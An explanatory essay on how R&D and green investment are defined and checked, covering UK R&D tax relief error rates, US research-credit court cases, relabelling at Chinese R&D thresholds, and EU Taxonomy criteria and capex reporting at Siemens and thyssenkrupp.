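The UK government pays companies for the R&D they report to HMRC, but not for the R&D they report to ONS. This gives them a motive for relabelling, which means moving existing costs into a favoured category without changing what anyone does. At the rates in force until 2023, a small company could deduct £230 from its profits for every £100 it spent on R&D. If this left it with a loss, it could claim 14.5% of the loss in cash, so £100 of R&D earned it about £33. A loss-making small company that did no R&D could therefore collect about £33,000 by describing one manager's £100,000 salary as R&D.

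The suggestion to relabel ordinary work as R&D may come from an adviser. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes an imaginary restaurant whose adviser knows little about the business but suggests that developing recipes is R&D. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief, of which the adviser takes £1,600. A year later HMRC rejects the claim and demands the whole £4,000 back, with interest. An adviser who takes a share of the relief gains from interpreting the definition of R&D broadly, while the company remains responsible for the claim.

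### The UK and US tax definitions

The UK defines R&D in official guidelines that have the force of law. HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023) reproduces the text, under which R&D takes place "when a project seeks to achieve an advance in science or technology". Activities count if they contribute directly to the advance by resolving scientific or technological uncertainty, as do certain indirect activities related to the project.

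Much of the UK definition matches the Frascati Manual, including the focus on projects and the exclusion of purely commercial uncertainty. But the UK definition covers fewer fields. Historical research can count as R&D for statistical purposes but not for tax relief. The *Guidelines on the meaning of research and development for tax purposes* have counted advances in mathematics as science only since April 2023. The UK definition also has no separate tests for creativity or reproducibility.

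In the United States, section 41 of the tax code sets the terms of a research credit that Congress created in 1981. A company must pass four tests for each "business component", such as a product or a manufacturing process:

- The spending must address uncertainty about how to develop or improve the component.
- The research must seek technological information, which means it has to draw on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science, as Iowa State University's *Research Credits on the Farm* explains.
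- The company must intend to use the information in a new or improved component.
- Substantially all of the research activities must belong to a process of experimentation, in which the company evaluates possible solutions, for example by modelling or systematic trial and error.

In practice, "substantially all" means at least 80%, as Judge Brennan (2023), in *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, explained.

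The Frascati Manual counts basic research, which is unlikely to pass an American test that requires a product or process. The Manual also sets no minimum share of experimental work, whereas section 41 requires at least 80% of a company's research on a component to be experimentation, so the company has to measure that share. The credit also applies only to the increase in research over a base amount, so a company has to measure its qualifying research to calculate its credit.

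### HMRC's random checks

HMRC used to know little about how often companies stretched the definition of R&D. It assessed every claim for risk but acknowledged in 2023 that it could examine only a limited number in detail. Claims that look suspicious are a poor guide to the rest, so HMRC staff also examined a random sample of 500 claims received from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in 2020–21.

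TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) compared the results with HMRC's earlier estimate for the same year. The estimated rate of error and fraud in the SME scheme rose from 5.5% of the relief to 24.4%, and the estimated total across all R&D relief rose from £338 million to £1.13 billion, solely because the estimation method had changed.

HMRC drew two further samples, of 404 and 350 claims. These random enquiries left out large companies, which claimed under a separate scheme, the R&D expenditure credit. Until its 2025–26 accounts, HMRC estimated large companies' errors from administrative data and assumptions. For the 2025–26 accounts, experienced caseworkers reviewed random samples of these companies' claims.

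| Year | SME scheme | Expenditure credit | Both schemes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | £493 million |

The 2022–23 total comes from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments. That year's rates by scheme come from ABGI's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* (2025), and the other figures are HMRC's.

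The latest full estimate is 6.4%, for 2023–24. HMRC puts the likely range at 3.8% to 11.1%, because the estimate depends on a small number of cases. HMRC's figure for 2025–26 is 5.3%, or £475 million, but it describes this as illustrative until it has enough results from checks. The NAO still considered the amount large enough to qualify its audit opinion on HMRC's spending.

"Error and fraud" covers everything from honest mistakes to crime. In the second sample, HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases, which made up about 5% of the value claimed. About half of the claims were entirely valid. In another 21%, the company had done some R&D but claimed too much. In the remaining 30%, it had done no qualifying R&D, so the error went beyond misjudging where a project stopped being R&D.

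Error rates varied by sector, claim history and claim size. In hotels and catering, 91% of the value claimed was wrong, compared with 15% in manufacturing. The figure was 64% for companies claiming for the first time and 21% for the others. Three-quarters of claims for spending above £1 million were fully valid, a higher proportion than in any smaller size band. A tax authority can use these patterns to decide which claims to check, but manufacturers still accounted for about £180 million of the errors because they claimed much more than hotels and caterers did.

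### New controls and the fall in errors

The government introduced several controls between 2021 and 2024. It first capped an SME's claim according to the payroll taxes the company pays, which makes it harder for a company with few employees to claim a large sum. For accounting periods from April 2023, companies may have to notify HMRC in advance that they intend to claim. This makes it harder for an adviser to approach a company years later and reconstruct a research project from old invoices.

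Since August 2023, every claim has needed an additional information form, in which the company must describe its projects, name an officer responsible for the claim and identify any advisers who helped prepare it. Before this, about half of claimants had sent no supporting information. The restaurant would now have to explain which scientific or technological uncertainty its recipes resolved.

The government also stopped most advisers from receiving their clients' payments. More than 90% of the claims that were fraudulent or showed signs of fraud had directed the money to an account in someone else's name. HMRC increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500. In 2023–24 it checked roughly one claim in six and found that 77% of those needed correcting. This is much higher than the rate in the random samples, partly because HMRC now chose claims that looked risky.

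The error rate in the SME scheme fell from 25.8% in 2021–22 to 14.7% the following year. The controls probably contributed. HMRC drew its third random sample entirely from claims filed after the new form came in. The number of SME claims also fell by 23% over the same period, and the value of claims fell most in sectors such as hospitality and the arts, where HMRC expects little R&D.

Lower relief rates cannot explain the improvement in the third sample, which covered spending from accounting periods that ended in 2022–23, before the government made the SME scheme less generous in April 2023. The cut could have discouraged bad claims later, because a loss-making company that had received about £33 for £100 of R&D would now receive less than £19.

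It is harder to say which control worked, because the controls overlapped with the extra checks and with letters warning companies in high-risk sectors. The 2022–23 figure is also uncertain. HMRC combined the third sample's results with the older error rate, which it applied to claims filed before the form existed, and it forecast the outcome of the 15% of cases that were still open. The error rate has clearly fallen since 2021–22, but the further drop to 11.1% in 2023–24 is not statistically significant.

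### Do strict checks deter valid claims?

A fall in claims is an improvement only if the missing claims were invalid. When HMRC published its first random results in July 2023, the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) warned that the response should not harm genuine claims. *Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process*, written by advisers in Taxation, said that the random enquiries were already catching some genuine claims.

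The checks are a burden on companies. In 2023–24 a check took an average of 246 days, and nearly a quarter ended without a correction to the claim. Complaints doubled to 423, and HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 it decided that year. These complaints were about how HMRC treated companies, so they do not show that it rejected valid claims. When companies asked for a formal review, HMRC's reviewers upheld 214 of the 251 decisions they considered, changed 33 and cancelled fewer than five.

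These reviews cover only companies that persisted. Challinor (2025), in *HMRC ANNUAL REPORT 2024-25*, argued that some companies had withdrawn valid claims during an enquiry. Her firm advises claimants, so it has an interest in the argument, but companies do have an incentive to withdraw, since defending a £4,000 claim could easily cost more than £4,000. HMRC reports that it settled 89% of checks by agreement, and some of those companies may have agreed because they could not afford to continue. If HMRC counts such claims as errors, its estimates of error and fraud are too high.

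The value of claims fell most among those for less than £20,000 of spending. In the 2021–22 sample, 56% of claims for under £10,000 and 47% of those for £10,000 to £20,000 were fully valid. Unless the invalid claims were much more likely to disappear, the controls probably discouraged a substantial number of small companies that had done real R&D. Nobody has measured how many, and the random enquiries cannot be used to do so because they cover only the claims that companies file.

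Some valid claims also failed because of a mistyped tax reference or accounting date on the new form. Since July 2025 companies have been able to rescue such claims by showing that the typing error was the only problem, according to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes*. ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update* describes a free service that gives SMEs guidance on difficult parts of a claim before they submit it, which the government began trialling for a year in May 2026. A company that uses it can learn of a problem before it has spent the money, and without going through a 246-day enquiry.

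### Missing records in two American cases

A project description does not prove that the work took place as described. In the United States, companies that challenge the tax authority in court may have to prove their claims project by project, and some have lost because they could not.

In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Buch (2019) ruled on research credits that an Illinois flour company had claimed for two tax years. An accounting firm had prepared the credit studies from employee interviews and documents the company supplied, according to EY's *Wheat milling company failed to show activities qualified for research credit* (2019). The court applied the four tests to each project and found that none qualified. RSM's *Tax Court disallows R&D credit for insufficient evidence* (2019) reported that the company lost credits of $122,424 for the first year and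 $116,246 for the second.

The Tax Adviser explained that the company lacked documents to show that substantially all of its research activities formed a process of experimentation. Such documents would record what the staff did not know at the start, which solutions they compared and what each trial showed, as in the pump manufacturer's log of failed coatings. Employees can tell an accountant that a project happened and roughly how long it took, but years later they may struggle to reconstruct the trials. Bloomberg Tax's *Research Credit Tests Not Proven* (2019) noted that the court accepted that the company had relied on its accountants in good faith, so a company can be honest and still be unable to support its figure.

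The *Little Sandy Coal* case depended on the 80% requirement. The company owned a shipbuilder that had developed 11 vessels, and both sides agreed to treat two of them as representative on most issues. The company argued that it met the requirement because more than 80% of each vessel's elements differed from those of earlier vessels (Tax Notes, *Tanker, Dry Dock Development Not Qualified for Research Credits*, 2021).

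This argument fails because a ship can be mostly new even when little of the work on it is experimental. A welder, for example, may join the plates of an entirely new hull the same way as before. The company needed records showing what share of its employees' work on each vessel was experimental. According to EY (2023), it won part of the legal argument on appeal about which expenses belong in the calculation, but still lost because it could not substantiate the amounts.

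The same appeals court rejected another credit in *Moore v. Commissioner* (2024, reproduced on FindLaw). The evidence did not show what fraction of one man's research had involved experimentation, so the court could not tell how much qualifying research there had been or whether it had increased.

### Relabelling at China's R&D thresholds

Economists have also found relabelling in company accounts without examining individual projects. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a Chinese programme that lowers the tax rate on a company's profits if its R&D exceeds a certain share of its sales. The threshold depends on the company's size, and companies just below it get no tax cut.

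Suppose a company has sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and R&D spending of 3.6 million, and its tax rate will fall from 25% to 15% if it raises R&D to 4% of sales. An extra 400,000 yuan of R&D would then save it 1 million yuan in tax. The company can hire more researchers, or it can move 400,000 yuan of office costs into its R&D account and get the same tax cut without spending any more.

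Such a threshold causes bunching, in which unusually few companies report an R&D share just below the threshold and unusually many report one at or just above it. Without the threshold, the shares would be spread fairly smoothly. But bunching alone cannot show whether companies did more research or relabelled other spending, because either can raise a company's reported share to the threshold.

A company's other reported costs help to distinguish real increases in R&D from relabelling. Hiring more researchers raises R&D spending without necessarily changing office costs, whereas relabelling office costs as R&D lowers reported office costs by the amount it adds to R&D. Chen and colleagues found signs that companies were relabelling administrative expenses in this way. They used a model of companies' choices to estimate that 24.2% of the reported R&D was relabelled. They also estimated that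 doubling real R&D would raise a company's productivity by 9%, a gain that relabelling would not bring.

The 24.2% is close to HMRC's first estimate for small companies only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. HMRC's figure is the share of relief that examiners considered wrong, including honest mistakes. The Chinese figure is the estimated share of reported spending that was relabelled, and it depends on a model's assumptions about how companies weigh the tax saving against the risk and cost of misreporting.

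Comparing costs can also overstate or understate relabelling. A company that really cut its office staff to pay for more researchers would look as if it had relabelled, while one that relabelled factory wages might go unnoticed. The result also comes from one country's programme, in which a small change in reported R&D could bring a large tax cut, so the relabelled share could be quite different under a relief that pays the same rate on every pound. The method also estimates relabelling only across a large group of companies. To find out whether a particular company relabelled its costs, an auditor would need that company's own records.

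## Setting a quality threshold: how the EU Taxonomy screens green activities

Good records can prove that a company spent money on research, but not that the research was useful. The Frascati Manual excludes usefulness by design and counts spending on failed projects in full. The EU wanted its definition of green investment to test performance as well, so the EU Taxonomy lists activities and sets a performance standard for each one. Without a minimum standard, a power company that replaced an old gas turbine with a slightly cleaner one could call all of the money green because it was spent on reducing emissions.

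### Eligibility and alignment

An activity is Taxonomy-eligible if it matches a description on the list, however well or badly the company performs it. Industry codes can help a company find the right entry, but the written description normally decides, according to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2025). To be Taxonomy-aligned, the activity must also meet four conditions in the Taxonomy Regulation, the 2020 law behind the list:

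- It contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives: climate change mitigation (cutting or avoiding greenhouse gas emissions), adaptation to climate change, the protection of water and marine resources, the transition to a circular economy, the prevention of pollution, and the protection of biodiversity.
- It does no significant harm to any of the other five.
- The company meets minimum safeguards on human rights and business conduct.
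- The activity complies with the technical screening criteria.

In the technical screening criteria, the Commission defines what counts as a "substantial" contribution and "significant" harm for each activity, often in numbers. The safeguards apply to the company rather than the plant, and require it to have procedures in line with the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the UN's principles on business and human rights. A well-run solar farm is therefore not aligned if its owner has no such procedures.

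A strong result on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. A hydroelectric dam that avoids large carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions but does significant harm to a river's wildlife is not aligned with the Taxonomy.

### A gas-fired power station

Suppose a company replaces a 350-megawatt coal-fired power station with a 400-megawatt gas-fired one. The new station is eligible because the list includes electricity generation from fossil gas. According to EUbusiness' *EU Taxonomy Complementary Climate Delegated Act covering certain nuclear and gas activities* (2022), which carries the Commission's explanation of the rules, such a station can make a substantial contribution to mitigation in two ways.

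The simpler way is to keep emissions below 100 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour (kWh) over the life cycle, a limit that does not depend on the technology. CO2-equivalent is a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. A gas-fired station would need equipment to capture and store its CO2 to get that low. Our station has none, so it must meet a longer set of conditions:

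| Condition | The imaginary station |
|---|---|
| Construction permit by 2030 | Permit granted in 2026 |
| Renewables not available at sufficient scale | Local wind and solar sites cannot replace the coal-fired station |
| Direct emissions below 270 grams per kWh, or at most 550 kilograms a year per kilowatt of capacity, averaged over 20 years | 350 grams per kWh, but only 1,500 hours of operation a year, which makes 525 kilograms |
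| Replaces a plant that burns solid or liquid fossil fuel | Replaces coal |
| Capacity no more than 15% above that of the old plant | 14% above |
| Full switch to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035 | The company commits to switching to hydrogen |
| Regular independent verification | An outside engineering firm checks compliance |

The station emits too much per kWh to meet the 270-gram limit, so it relies on the annual allowance. At 350 grams per kWh, 550 kilograms is enough for about 1,570 hours a year, or 18% of the time, which would suit a station that runs mainly when there is little wind or sun. But the allowance is an average over 20 years. If the station opened in January 2028, burned fossil gas until the end of 2035 and then ran only on hydrogen, which produces no CO2 when it burns, it could use the whole 20-year allowance in the first eight years. That would let it run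 for about 3,900 hours a year in that period, or 45% of the time, and still comply. Its compliance would depend on a supply of hydrogen that nobody could guarantee when the company first reported the station as aligned.

The two limits also cover different emissions. The limit of 100 applies to life-cycle emissions, which include methane that leaks before the gas reaches the power station, while the limit of 270 applies only to direct emissions, which the station itself releases. The second limit is therefore looser than the two figures suggest.

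Next, the company must show that the station does no significant harm to the other objectives. For adaptation, the test mainly covers the harm that climate change could do to the station. Mondaq's *EU Taxonomy Overhaul* describes the four steps of this test in the Commission's March 2026 draft. The company screens for hazards that could seriously affect the station during its lifetime, assesses those risks in detail and draws up a plan to reduce them. Because the station is new, the company must also carry out the plan before the station starts generating. The Commission has written similar standard tests for pollution and biodiversity. If the station passes and the company meets the safeguards, the activity is aligned.

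Now suppose that, to meet rising demand, the company builds a second station with the same turbines, fuel and emissions per kWh, without closing an old one. It is eligible for the same reason, but it is not aligned, because it does not replace a more polluting plant.

### Transitional and enabling activities

The first gas-fired station is aligned as a "transitional" activity. The EU uses this category for activities that could help the move to a climate-neutral economy and do not yet have a technologically and economically feasible low-carbon alternative. A wind farm does not fall into this category because wind power is already low-carbon.

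An "enabling" activity helps other activities contribute to an environmental objective, such as making equipment for producing hydrogen. Its environmental value depends on what customers do, which is difficult for the manufacturer to prove. In criteria it adopted in November 2026, the Commission dropped the requirement that these manufacturers show how customers will finally use the equipment. They will only have to show that it is suitable for production that meets the relevant criteria, according to *EU förenklar taxonomin* in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling. Such equipment can run on electricity from coal as well as from wind, so the new test is easier to pass but less closely tied to the environmental result.

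Research fits awkwardly into this system because a technology still in development has no performance to measure. For nuclear power, the Commission listed the technology itself. It included advanced reactors with a closed fuel cycle "to incentivise research and innovation". Spending on these reactors can count because they could reuse spent fuel and produce less waste. Unlike conventional reactors, they have no deadline for approval.

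### Who writes the criteria

The law delegates the technical screening criteria to the Commission, which must consult both an expert advisory body called the Platform on Sustainable Finance and a group of experts from the member states. Once the Commission adopts the criteria, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can reject them but not amend them. They have four months to object and can extend that period by two months.

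In May 2026 the Platform on Sustainable Finance (2026), an expert group that advises the Commission, responded to the Commission's latest draft with detailed, separate reviews of the climate criteria and the criteria for the other four objectives. It also identified five wider issues to address later, including whether the criteria for financing should differ from those for reporting on operations. But the Commission decides which advice to follow, and its decision on gas and nuclear power showed how far it could depart from its advisers' preferences.

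### The dispute over gas and nuclear power

The Commission included no transitional energy activities in its first climate criteria in 2021, but added gas and nuclear power in March 2022. New conventional reactors can qualify if they receive a construction permit by 2045, as can upgrades that extend the life of existing reactors if authorities approve them by 2040. The host country must already have a working disposal site for low-level radioactive waste and a detailed plan to open one for high-level waste by 2050. Operators may not send waste outside the EU for disposal.

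The Commission's advisers agreed that nuclear power is low-carbon but were less sure that it does no significant harm. The Commission therefore asked its science service, the Joint Research Centre, for a technical assessment, which two other groups of experts reviewed. According to the Commission, the assessment and the reviews concluded overall that existing EU safety and waste rules give people and the environment a high level of protection.

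The Platform raised a different objection, that some of the gas and nuclear activities belonged in a possible new "amber" category for intermediate performance. The Commission welcomed the idea but said that the climate crisis was too urgent to wait for it. It held no general public consultation on the proposal, arguing that the issues had been in the public domain since 2020 and that experts had examined them at length. After hearing from its advisers, the Commission strengthened the disclosure and verification requirements but made some of the criteria more flexible.

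The Commission defended including gas by citing its own modelling, in which natural gas supplies 22% of the EU's energy consumption in 2030 and 9% in 2050. This argument is weak, because a forecast that Europe will still burn gas does not show that a new gas-fired station is green. The requirement to replace coal or oil is a better justification, because it ties the label to a reduction in emissions. The Commission also noted that the Taxonomy does not oblige anyone to invest in gas or nuclear power, and that companies would have to disclose each separately so that investors could avoid them.

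That last safeguard may now be weaker. According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026), a bank that chooses to report under the rules that applied until the end of 2025 must include detailed gas and nuclear disclosures. Under the amended rules, the reporting forms contain only what the Commission considers essential.

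Parliament and the Council did not block the 2022 decision, so Austria challenged it in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Luxembourg supported Austria, while nine countries, including France, Poland and Finland, supported the Commission. The court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the Commission was entitled to conclude that nuclear power has near-zero emissions and that no low-carbon alternative could yet meet demand continuously and reliably at sufficient scale. The Commission did not have to require more protection than existing law provides, or consider uranium mining, which is a separate activity. For gas, the court accepted an approach that reduces emissions in stages while keeping energy supplies secure.

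Austria had also argued that investment in nuclear power would slow the growth of renewables. Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission’s classification of nuclear energy* explains that the court deferred to the Commission on this point because the Commission had relied on research that indicated the opposite. The court therefore ruled that the Commission was allowed to include gas and nuclear power, without deciding whether this was the best choice. The renewable energy lobby group EREF complained in *EU Court ruling on Taxonomy sets dangerous precedent for sustainable finance* (2025) that the ruling gave the Commission too much leeway and damaged the system's credibility. EREF's members compete with gas and nuclear power for investment, but the ruling does give the Commission leeway.

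Austria appealed in November 2025 to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power and Gas* lists Austria's grounds: the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, the Commission broke important procedural rules, and the decision was too fundamental for the Commission to make under delegated powers. The appeal is limited to points of law. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by late November 2026.

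The General Court does not always side with the Commission. In June 2026 it ruled for Dassault Aviation, a French aircraft maker, against criteria that excluded business jets. The Commission had compared business jets with other forms of transport by their CO2 emissions per passenger-kilometre. According to *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria*, an article by the law firm Jones Day on Mondaq, the court objected that this figure measures the use of aircraft, while the listed activity was manufacturing them. The court also found it "manifestly arbitrary" that the criteria took into account the ability to run on sustainable fuel for commercial aircraft but not for business jets.

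The court annulled the entire section on aircraft manufacturing, including the criteria for airliners. The Commission decided not to appeal and plans to write a new section, according to Eunews' *Private jets and sustainability* (2026). The two rulings suggest that the Commission has wide discretion over how strict to make a threshold, but much less over whether it measures the right activity.

### Changes to the criteria in 2025 and 2026

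Companies have long complained that the criteria are too complex and repetitive, particularly the tests for significant harm. In July 2025 the Commission adopted a first set of changes, which took effect in January 2026. The changes let companies skip assessing minor activities and simplified the pollution criteria on the use and presence of certain chemicals, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus Update*.

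A much larger revision followed on 26 November 2026. Parliament and the Council still have to examine it, and if neither objects, the new criteria will apply from January 2028. The definitions affect a lot of money, as companies have put €1.2 trillion of capital investment into aligned activities since 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*.

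The consultancy Nexio Projects (2026) reported that the March draft did not change the greenhouse gas thresholds, so the gas limits are probably unchanged. According to Miljö & Utveckling, the revision changes many other requirements, such as the share of recycled material in plastic packaging, and how companies prove that they meet them. Companies had told the Commission that they were reporting much lower aligned shares because they could not document that they met every criterion. A low share can therefore result from poor records rather than poor performance, as with the American companies that lost their research credits.

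Under the new rules, a company can use a valid environmental permit as evidence for the water criteria, and an independent certificate as supporting evidence in forestry. This seems reasonable, since someone else has already checked the facts. The Commission also removed the chemical criteria for some transport and service activities, because companies do not always know which chemicals their suppliers use. This change is harder to reconcile with its stated aim of simplifying the rules without lowering environmental ambition, because those chemicals can still be harmful.

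The Commission was stricter with medicines. Drug companies had said that requirements such as biodegradability conflicted with the quality and medical effect of their products. The Commission concluded that deleting those requirements and keeping the rest would classify established industry practice as a substantial contribution to preventing pollution, so it removed drug manufacturing from that part of the list.

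Because of these revisions, a company's aligned share may rise or fall in 2028 even if its business stays the same. Anyone comparing the figures over time will need to know which criteria the company used each year.

### Numerical thresholds and general principles

A numerical threshold makes it easier for assessors to agree and for investors to compare companies. Engineers who measure the same power station's emissions should get nearly the same result, whereas engineers acting in good faith could disagree about how much of the fighter-bomber's flight testing was R&D. Someone still has to judge whether renewables are available "at sufficient scale" near the gas-fired station, and by April 2026 the Commission had issued at least seven notices to explain the Taxonomy's rules.

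This consistency comes with narrower coverage. Each technical screening criterion applies only to the activities for which the Commission wrote it, whereas the Frascati Manual's five criteria apply to research in any field, including fields that did not exist when the OECD wrote them. Since the Dassault ruling, a company that develops a much cleaner aircraft has had no aircraft-manufacturing criteria to meet, so it cannot report that work as aligned under them.

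A threshold also ignores the size of an improvement. Under the 100-gram limit, a power station that cuts its life-cycle emissions from 400 grams per kWh to 110 gets no credit, while one that goes from 101 to 99 gets full credit. As with the Chinese R&D threshold, a company just above the limit has a strong incentive to get under it, either by cutting emissions or by changing how it calculates them.

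By contrast, the EU's general sustainability reporting standards set out how companies should report their effects on the environment and society but contain no performance thresholds. They can cover industries that are not on the Taxonomy's list, but readers must judge whether the reported performance is good. The Taxonomy's own minimum safeguards also rely on general principles. They apply to companies in every industry and normally change automatically when the OECD or the UN revises its guidelines, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company's human rights procedures are good enough.

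## Calculating the green share of capital expenditure, including planned spending

The European Commission sets out the formula in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2021), its rules on how companies report their Taxonomy figures. A company divides its qualifying capex for the year by its total capex for that year. Qualifying capex includes spending on activities that meet the Taxonomy criteria, and some spending on activities that do not meet them yet, provided the company has a plan to bring them up to standard. Part of the published share can therefore depend on work that the company has not finished.

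### The capex formula

The denominator is everything the company added to its tangible and intangible assets during the financial year, such as buildings, machines, patents and capitalised software. It includes assets acquired by taking over another business, and leased assets if the company records the right to use them on its balance sheet. The company counts additions before depreciation and ignores revaluations and write-downs, so a rise in the price of its land does not change the share. As under the Frascati Manual, the whole cost of a machine counts in the year of purchase.

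Spending can enter the numerator by any of three routes:

- It relates to assets or processes that belong to Taxonomy-aligned activities.
- It is part of a CapEx plan, a disclosed, management-approved plan to expand aligned activities or to bring eligible ones up to the criteria.
- It buys the output of an aligned activity or pays for an individual measure that cuts emissions, and the measure is in operation within 18 months.

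The third route helps companies whose main business is not on the list. A supermarket chain cannot report aligned spending for selling groceries, but it can count solar panels it puts on its roofs if they meet the criteria.

Suppose a cement company invests €250 million in a year:

| Spending | Amount | Route into the numerator | Share of all capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement line that already meets the criteria | €40 million | Aligned activity | 16% |
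| Upgrade of an older line | €20 million | CapEx plan | 8% |
| Solar panels on warehouses | €5 million | Individual measure | 2% |
| Diesel lorries for its haulage business | €20 million | None | 0% |
| Quarries and other assets not on the list | €165 million | None | 0% |
| **Total** | **€250 million** | **€65 million qualifies** | **26%** |

The aligned share is (40 + 20 + 5) ÷ 250, or 26%. Fund managers use this figure to calculate the aligned share of their funds. A fund with €10 million invested in the company would count €2.6 million of it as aligned on the capex measure.

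Takeovers can change the share substantially. If the cement company also bought a wind-farm operator with €100 million of aligned assets, its share would jump to 165 ÷ 350, or 47%, even though the turbines were already running under their previous owner. At the German engineering group Siemens, the aligned share rose from 18.2% to 39.6% in its 2025 financial year, mainly because it acquired Altair, a software company, according to Siemens' *Sustainability Statement*. Of the €3.2 billion of aligned capex, €2.2 billion was for intangible assets that came with acquisitions. Subtracting that €2.2 billion from both the numerator and the denominator gives a share of about 16%, slightly lower than the year before. This is a rough estimate, because the published amounts are rounded and the acquisitions may also have brought in assets that were not aligned. Readers can make this correction because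 companies must show separately how much of their aligned capex came from acquisitions.

The opex share follows the same three routes, but its denominator is much narrower than the name suggests. The denominator covers R&D, building renovation, short-term leases, maintenance and other direct costs of keeping property and equipment working. A cement company would leave out fuel, raw materials and the wages of its sales staff. At Siemens, R&D accounted for €2.7 billion of the €2.9 billion of aligned opex.

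### Links to the accounts

For capex and turnover, a company has to refer to the matching lines in its financial statements. If it follows international accounting standards, the European Commission specifies which disclosures to add up, covering property and equipment, intangible assets, investment property, farming assets and leases. The company has little freedom over the denominator, because the total has to agree with its published accounts. The numerator depends much more on judgement, so the company must explain how it decided which spending to include.

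Shared facilities are one case where a company has to use judgement. Suppose €10 million of the cement company's spending went on a grinding mill that serves two lines, only one of which meets the criteria. If the aligned line earns 60% of the revenue but makes 40% of the cement, the company could count €6 million by splitting the spending by revenue, or €4 million by splitting it by output. The Commission lets the company choose a method, provided it suits the production process and reflects its technical features, and requires the company to explain the basis for the split.

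When Siemens needs to divide capex and opex between activities, it does so by their shares of revenue. This is practical for a group with thousands of products, but revenue reflects what customers pay for now, while much capex is for products that do not exist yet. A company with a profitable green product and an expanding polluting one could attribute too much of its new investment to the green one.

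The Commission also forbids double counting. If a new factory contributes to both climate mitigation and the circular economy, the company can show its cost under both objectives in the detailed table but must count it only once in the total. A company cannot count R&D in opex if it has already counted it in capex. A company that has issued green bonds, which raise money for specific environmental projects, must also publish a capex share adjusted for the spending the bonds financed. Otherwise, one investor could count a wind farm through the bond while another counted it through the company's overall share.

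### How CapEx plans work

Without CapEx plans, the cement company could not count the upgrade of its old line until the line met the criteria, and by then it would have spent most of the money. The capex share is useful to investors because it shows that a company is changing direction, and leaving out the upgrade would hide that change.

A plan must aim either to expand aligned activities or to make eligible ones aligned within five years. The company's management body must approve it, directly or by delegation, and the company must disclose it for each economic activity. The disclosure covers the environmental objectives, the expected completion date, and the capital cost for the year and for the whole plan. A plan can last longer than five years, up to a maximum of ten, only if specific features of the activity and the upgrade objectively justify it. The company must publish that justification.

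If a plan fails to meet these conditions, the company must restate the capex shares it has already published. In our example, the €20 million would drop out of the numerator, leaving (40 + 5) ÷ 250, or 18%. If the company had spent the same amounts in each of the previous three years, it would have to correct those years' figures from 26% to 18%. It must also report and explain material changes to a plan every year, and restate any past figures they affect.

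Restatement makes it risky for a company to announce a plan it does not intend to carry out, but the correction may come years later, after investors have acted on the higher figure. The wording is also open to dispute, because the conditions concern what the plan aims to do and by when, and the managers who approved the plan are the first to judge whether it still meets them.

A change in the technical screening criteria can give the company more time. If the company updates its plan to the new criteria within two years, the five-year period restarts. Otherwise, it must restate the numerator. Suppose the cement company's plan began in January 2025 and the Commission's new criteria apply from January 2028. If the two years run from that date, the company could update its plan in January 2030 and finish in January 2035. It could then have counted its first spending as aligned ten years before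 the line met any criteria. It seems fair not to penalise a company for the Commission's rule changes, but frequent revisions could postpone the deadline for a long time.

### Plans at Siemens and thyssenkrupp

Siemens has a CapEx plan for buildings designed to minimise energy use and carbon emissions. In its 2023 financial year, it reported €116 million of aligned capex under the plan, with a total budget of €1.4 billion and planned completion by fiscal 2028. Two years later, it reported €304 million for the year, with a total budget of €1.6 billion and planned completion by fiscal 2029.

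The later date does not necessarily mean that any building is late. Siemens adds new projects to the plan and removes finished ones, so the budget and end date describe a changing group of buildings. This is a sensible way to manage property, but outsiders cannot tell from the published total whether the buildings in the 2023 plan are on schedule. The budget also includes costs that Siemens cannot capitalise, so adding up the yearly capex figures would not show how much of it Siemens has spent. If Siemens had to remove the €304 million, the group's aligned share for 2025 would fall only from 39.6% to about 36%.

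The steelmaker thyssenkrupp's plan, which its executive board approved in February 2023, covers a single change of technology, from conventional to low-carbon steel production. According to the company's *CapEx plan to expand taxonomy alignment*, it spent €132 million in the first two financial years and €90 million in 2024–25, after deducting public funding.

During 2024–25 thyssenkrupp extended the spending to its 2028–29 financial year, which takes the plan past the five-year limit. It justified the extension by saying that switching several production steps to the new process was complex. The company had previously expected to spend another €542 million. It raised this by an amount it described only as in the mid three-digit millions of euros, which could roughly double the expected spending. It did not change its earlier figures because, it said, the new technology could still meet the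 criteria.

The ten-year limit appears to be meant for extensions like this one, because rebuilding a steelworks takes longer than building an office. But almost any large industrial project is complex, and most companies could easily find a technical reason for a delay. Investors do at least learn from the disclosure that the project will take longer and cost more than planned, and they can compare next year's report with this one.

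### What companies have reported

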